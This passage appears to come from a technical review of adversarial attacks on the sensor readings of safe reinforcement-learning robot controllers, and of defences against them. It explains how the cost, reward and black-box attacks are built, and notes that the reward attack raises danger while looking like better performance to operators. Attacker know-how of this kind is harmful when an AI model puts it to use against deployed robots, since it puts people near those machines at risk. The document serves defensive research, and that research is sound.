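This policy keeps the object within the limit for sensor errors of up to 0.5, but an adversary can break the limit with any larger error. If readings are wrong by at most $\epsilon$, the policy's move leaves the object within 0.5 or $\epsilon$ of zero, whichever is larger, and the push can then move it up to 0.5 farther. If the pushes never exceed 0.2, the tolerable error rises to 0.8. False readings and pushes use up the same margin, so a designer has to account for them together.

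*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gave the standard model of such attacks. An adversary $\nu$ replaces each true state $s$ with a false one, $\nu(s)$, from a set $B(s)$ of permitted readings. Usually $B(s)$ contains every reading within $\epsilon$ of the true state in each coordinate. The policy draws its action from $\pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s))$, while the next state still follows $P(\cdot \mid s,a)$.

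The attack thus replaces $\pi$ with a different policy, $\pi \circ \nu$, and leaves the MDP unchanged. A theorem about the costs of $\pi$ does not apply to $\pi \circ \nu$, whether the constraint limits the average cost or must hold almost surely.

### Why the best policy has no margin

*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) studies how these attacks affect a safety constraint that limits the expected discounted cost to a budget $d$.

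A policy is tempting if it earns more reward than the best feasible policy. Such a policy must violate the constraint, since otherwise it would be the best feasible policy. If a problem has no tempting policies, maximising the reward gives a safe policy without any special method.

When tempting policies exist, the best feasible policy has an expected cost of exactly $d$. Suppose that $d = 5$, that a policy proposed as optimal has a cost of 3 and a reward of 100, and that a tempting policy has a cost of 11 and a reward of 140. Following the tempting policy in a random quarter of runs and the proposed policy in the rest gives an average cost of $0.25 \times 11 + 0.75 \times 3 = 5$ and an average reward of 110. This mixture is feasible and earns more, so the proposed policy was not optimal. The same argument works whenever the expected cost is below $d$.

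An optimal policy therefore has no slack, so any attack that raises its expected cost makes it infeasible. The proof needs policies that can make a random choice at the start and remember it, though Liu and colleagues note that most environments do not require such policies.

### Raising the cost, or raising the reward

The more obvious of their two attacks looks for the false reading that leads to the most harm. It uses a critic $Q_c(s,a)$, a network that estimates the total future cost after action $a$ in state $s$:

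$$\nu_{\text{cost}}(s) = \arg\max_{\tilde s \in B(s)} \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde s)}\big[ Q_c(s,a) \big].$$

The false state $\tilde s$ determines the action, but the critic evaluates that action in the true state $s$. Since the policy and the critic are neural networks, the attacker can calculate which way to shift the observation, then shift it in many small steps. The search takes about 10 milliseconds but requires full access to both networks.

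The other attack is the same except that it uses the reward critic, to try to increase the robot's reward. If it succeeds against an optimal policy, the attacked policy earns more reward than any policy that satisfies the constraint. The attacked policy is therefore tempting and must violate the constraint. For instance, if a car is rewarded for speed and already drives at the speed limit, it can earn more only by exceeding the limit.

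The reward attack is hard to notice. Liu and colleagues point out that operators can easily monitor speed or progress towards a goal, while a safety signal may show nothing until the robot hits something. Operators also tend to set alarms for poor performance, so a vehicle that arrives early does not look faulty.

Attacks designed for ordinary reinforcement learning are meant to lower the reward, which is easier to spot and may even make the robot safer. When Liu and colleagues used such an attack on a simulated car, its reward fell from 561 to 497 and its safety cost from 0.15 to zero.

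### Six simulated robots under attack

The attacks were tested on a car, a drone and a four-legged "ant". In the Run task, the robot earns reward for moving fast between two boundaries and incurs a cost when it crosses a boundary or exceeds a speed limit. In the Circle task, it earns reward for following a circle, part of which lies outside the safe region.

The main tests used PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of 5 on the average cost per episode. The attack radius was 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the drone and the ant. The table gives average costs over five training runs with 50 test episodes each. The "hardened" policies were trained against the reward attack, and their column shows the higher of their costs under the two attacks.

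| Task | No attack | Cost attack | Reward attack | Hardened policy | Reward lost by hardening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.16 | 184.0 | 184.1 | 0.04 | 11% |
| Drone-Run | 0.00 | 79.0 | 78.8 | 6.62 | 35% |
| Ant-Run | 1.30 | 65.6 | 120.7 | 1.56 | 15% |
| Car-Circle | 1.32 | 38.6 | 89.2 | 2.21 | 39% |
| Drone-Circle | 4.55 | 24.1 | 20.0 | 6.77 | 49% |
| Ant-Circle | 4.47 | 67.4 | 80.6 | 5.72 | 34% |

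In Car-Run, the car almost never broke a limit without an attack, but the small errors introduced by either attack raised its cost to 184 in 200 steps. Random errors within the same radius produced a cost of about 17. The attacks also raised the car's reward from 561 to 625, so someone monitoring only reward would have seen an improvement.

The reward attack did not always go unnoticed. It raised the reward in four of the six tasks but cut it by a third on Car-Circle and by more than four fifths on Drone-Circle.

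I don't think the theorem about optimal policies explains these results. All six policies had average costs below the cost limit, and some had almost none, so they were not on the boundary the theorem describes. A likelier reason is that they operated close to a physical limit. A car just below the speed limit has a cost of zero, but a small error in its speed reading can push it over.

### Training against the attacks

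Liu and colleagues harden a policy by running the attack during training. The policy acts on false readings as it collects experience, but the algorithm computes rewards and costs from what really happens. The critics that guide the attack learn alongside the policy, and the radius grows gradually so that early training is not too difficult.

This greatly reduced the costs under attack, as the table shows, but the hardened policies earned 11% to 49% less reward when nobody attacked them. In three of the six tasks, their average cost under the stronger attack was still above 5.

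Policies trained against the cost attack kept their average cost at 3 or less under that attack, but the reward attack raised it above 5 in five of the six tasks. In theory, training against the most harmful attack in the radius should be enough, because a policy whose expected cost stays within the limit under that attack stays within it under all the others. The cost attack therefore cannot have been the most harmful one. One reason may be that its critic estimates future costs as if the attack stopped after the current step.

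Training on random errors is a poor substitute for training on attacks. A car trained on random errors still had a cost of 184 on Car-Run under the cost attack. Liu and colleagues also tried a regularizer, a term in the training objective that penalizes the policy for acting differently on the true and the false reading. It helped on Car-Run but not reliably on other tasks.

They also prove a bound for policies that react smoothly to their readings. If $L$ limits how fast the distribution of actions changes with the reading, and each step costs at most 1, an attack of radius $\epsilon$ cannot raise the expected cost of a feasible policy above

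$$d + 2L\epsilon \left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma} + \frac{4\gamma L\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right)\left(p + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

where $p$ is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state in one step. The bound correctly identifies smoothness and a small radius as protection, but it is too loose to use. With their discount factor of 0.995, no policy can have an expected cost above 200. For $d = 5$ and $p = 1$, the bound is below 200 only if $L\epsilon$ is below about 0.0012. At a radius of 0.05, action probabilities could then change by no more than about 2.5 percentage points when a reading changes by a whole unit. Such a policy would hardly react to its surroundings.

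### Would an almost-sure policy hold up better?

All the policies in these tests came from algorithms that limit expected cost. Besides PPO-Lagrangian, Liu and colleagues attacked FOCOPS, SAC-Lagrangian and CVPO, with similar results. On Car-Circle, for example, the average cost of the CVPO policies rose from 0.02 to 98. They cite Sauté RL but do not attack it. There appears to be no published observation attack on any policy trained for an almost-sure constraint, so what follows rests on reasoning alone.

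The mixing argument fails for an almost-sure constraint, because the runs that follow the tempting policy may exceed the budget. An optimal policy can therefore have an average cost well below $d$. This gap gives little protection, since an attack violates the constraint if it makes the probability of exceeding the budget positive.

In Sauté RL, an attacker can also falsify the safety state $z$, which is the remaining budget. If costs are undiscounted and the reading of $z$ is always 2 too high, an exactly optimal policy acts as if its budget were $d + 2$, so it exceeds the true budget $d$ by at most 2.

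A reading of $z$ that is too low may do more harm. Once $z$ appears negative, the penalty is the same whether or not further damage occurs, so even an exactly optimal policy need not avoid it. An attacker could wait until the budget is nearly used up and then make $z$ appear negative. A designer could prevent this by computing $z$ from a separate, protected sensor, but a false position reading could still lead the system to cause harm.

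### Certifying safety against every false reading

A policy that stays safe under one attack may still fail under a stronger one. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik, 2022) addresses this by computing a perturbation radius within which no sequence of false observations can lead the policy to an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. Its constraint forbids unsafe states altogether, so it is much closer to an almost-sure constraint than to a limit on average cost.

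They consider policies with two parts. One network estimates the state from a camera image, such as the positions of nearby cars, and another chooses an action for the estimated state. The certification algorithm, TASC, starts from a known state and a small radius, and then proceeds as follows:

1. It calculates a range that contains every state estimate the first network could produce from an altered image.
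2. It finds every action that the second network might choose for some estimate in that range.
3. It simulates each of these actions from the true state and repeats the calculation for the resulting states.

If no branch reaches an unsafe state within the chosen number of steps, TASC certifies the radius and tries a larger one. The first two steps can include actions that no attack could cause, but they never omit one that an attack could cause. The certified radius may therefore be smaller than the true one but never larger. Wu and colleagues prove this, and also that with exact action sets the error is no greater than the gap between the radii that TASC tries.

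The proof assumes that the environment is deterministic, the starting state is known, and the algorithm can simulate any action from any state. Training also requires the true state, which a simulator can supply. Each certificate covers one starting state, so a different arrangement of traffic needs a new certificate.

The assumption of a deterministic environment matters a great deal. Without pushes, the object at the start of this section tolerates sensor errors of up to 1, which is the radius a perfect version of the algorithm would certify over a long horizon. Pushes of up to 0.5 halve the tolerable error. To handle bounded pushes, the algorithm would have to track every possible next state as well as every possible action, which would make the search much larger.

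The certificate also holds only up to its horizon, and Wu and colleagues certified 5, 10 and 15 steps. In the earlier example without pushes, the object starts at zero and the policy can move it by at most 0.5 per step. It cannot pass 1 within two steps, so a two-step certificate would hold for sensor errors of any size. But with an error of 1.1, the object reaches 0.5, then 1.0, then 1.1 on the third step. Covering an endless run would require showing that every branch ends in a set that is invariant even under false readings.

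Wu and colleagues tested the method on three simulated driving tasks: following a three-lane highway, driving on a road with oncoming traffic, and taking an exit. They counted a state as unsafe if the car had collided with another or come within one unit of distance of it. With a horizon of 15 actions, TASC examined less than 0.001% of the full search tree in every case. With five actions per step, for example, the full tree would contain about 30 billion sequences of that length.

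Neither ordinary training nor a standard form of adversarial training produced meaningful certificates. The method with the most consistent results trained the complete policy against altered images, then separately trained the first network to estimate the true state from those images. It achieved both high reward and a useful certified radius in all three tasks. The training radii were between 1/255 and 3/255, or one to three brightness levels per pixel.

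Many other certificates concern the reward. A recent one comes from Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*. They bound a measure of reward that also penalizes variation between runs:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big] \approx \mathbb{E}[R] + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}[R], \qquad \beta < 0.$$

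The bound covers any attack whose combined alterations over the whole episode stay within a given limit. Policies trained to be moderately risk-averse had higher certified bounds, while very cautious ones had lower bounds because they earned too little reward. But a high reward is not evidence of safety when cost is separate from reward, as the reward attack shows.

The technique would also be hard to adapt to an almost-sure constraint, because it adds Gaussian noise to the policy's input. When the object is at 1, there is a positive probability that this noise makes the policy steer back too weakly, and a strong enough push then breaks the limit even without an attack.

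### Attacks and defences since 2025

Much of the recent work on observation attacks also leaves out the safety cost. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) argues that a true state and its altered version usually have the same best action, so an optimal policy is naturally robust. This is less plausible near a safety limit, since a car with a speed limit of 1.5 should keep its speed at 1.49 but brake at 1.51.

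*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) develops robust training for algorithms that reuse old experience, but it considers only the reward. Liu and colleagues had left the equivalent for safe reinforcement learning to future work. The attack in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also aims to reduce the reward. The paper reports that the best existing defences can withstand attacks restricted to a radius, even a large one, so resistance within a radius may not carry over to other kinds of false observation.

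*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that targets safety. The attacker has no access to the policy or its critics, only 20 recordings of safe behaviour and a matching environment for practice. The attacker uses these to train a substitute policy, a model that predicts the next observation, and a scoring model that separates the states in the recordings from those that the attacker's own policy visits. A high score is a rough sign of danger. At each step, the attacker picks the false observation for which the substitute policy's action leads to the highest predicted score, and passes it to the real policy.

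At the largest radii in the main tests, the attack raised the average cost from 0.1 to 257 on Car-Run and from 1.1 to 125 on Car-Circle, in episodes of up to 300 steps. In a driving simulator, it raised the average cost from 0.01 to 12 while reducing the reward by only 4%. The attack did more harm than random errors in 12 of 15 combinations of task and radius. In seven of those, it also did more harm than both of Liu and colleagues' attacks, which use the policy's own critics.

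Recordings of a different safe policy for the same task worked about as well, so keeping a robot's own data secret is not a reliable defence.

Fan and colleagues then attacked a small robot car on an indoor track. The car left the track in 17 of 19 drives under attack, compared with none of 20 without an attack and none of 5 with random errors of the same size. The attack altered the processed sensor data inside the software instead of trying to fool the camera, so an attacker would first have to break into the robot's perception system.

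They also tested the hardened policies that Liu and colleagues had released. The table gives average costs at a radius of 0.10.

| Defence | Car-Circle | Drone-Circle | Drone-Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Training against the reward attack | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Training against the cost attack | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Regulariser with the cost attack | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |

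Adversarial training helped little here, and on Drone-Run the hardened policies did worse than the undefended one. The test radius was two to four times the one Liu and colleagues had used in training, which made the test harsh, but the result still shows that the protection can disappear quickly outside the training radius.

The regulariser's success contradicts Liu and colleagues' earlier results on Car-Circle, where policies with this regulariser had an average cost of 91 under the cost attack at half the radius. Fan and colleagues tested only one trained policy per defence and task, so chance may explain part of the difference. The defence also reduced the reward on Drone-Run from 1,137 to 553 when there was no attack.

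A different defence, TCRL, addresses errors that are linked over time, such as a sensor that drifts. A slow drift can do great harm without any sudden jump that would reveal it. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, train a network to estimate a policy's cost under the worst false readings, without building an attacker. Let $\Omega(s')$ be the set of actions that false readings could cause in state $s'$. The worst-case cost satisfies

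$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[c(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a' \in \Omega(s')} Q(s',a')\Big].$$

This critic assumes that the attack continues, unlike the critic in the cost attack. The paper's training formula has a minimum in place of the maximum, presumably a misprint, since a minimum would estimate the best case. Xu and colleagues report that TCRL reduced the safety cost under such attacks by a factor of up to 191 in tests on four tasks. The constraint is still on expected cost, and a trained network only estimates the worst case, so the method does not certify that any single run stays within budget.

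Some policies resisted attack without special training because they kept a larger safety margin. Fan and colleagues tested Car-Run policies from FOCOPS that drove more slowly than the PPO-Lagrangian policy and earned 7% to 15% less reward. At attack radii up to 0.10, these policies incurred no safety cost, even when the attacker had access to their networks. At 0.20, their costs were between 29 and 68, compared with 257 for the PPO-Lagrangian policy.
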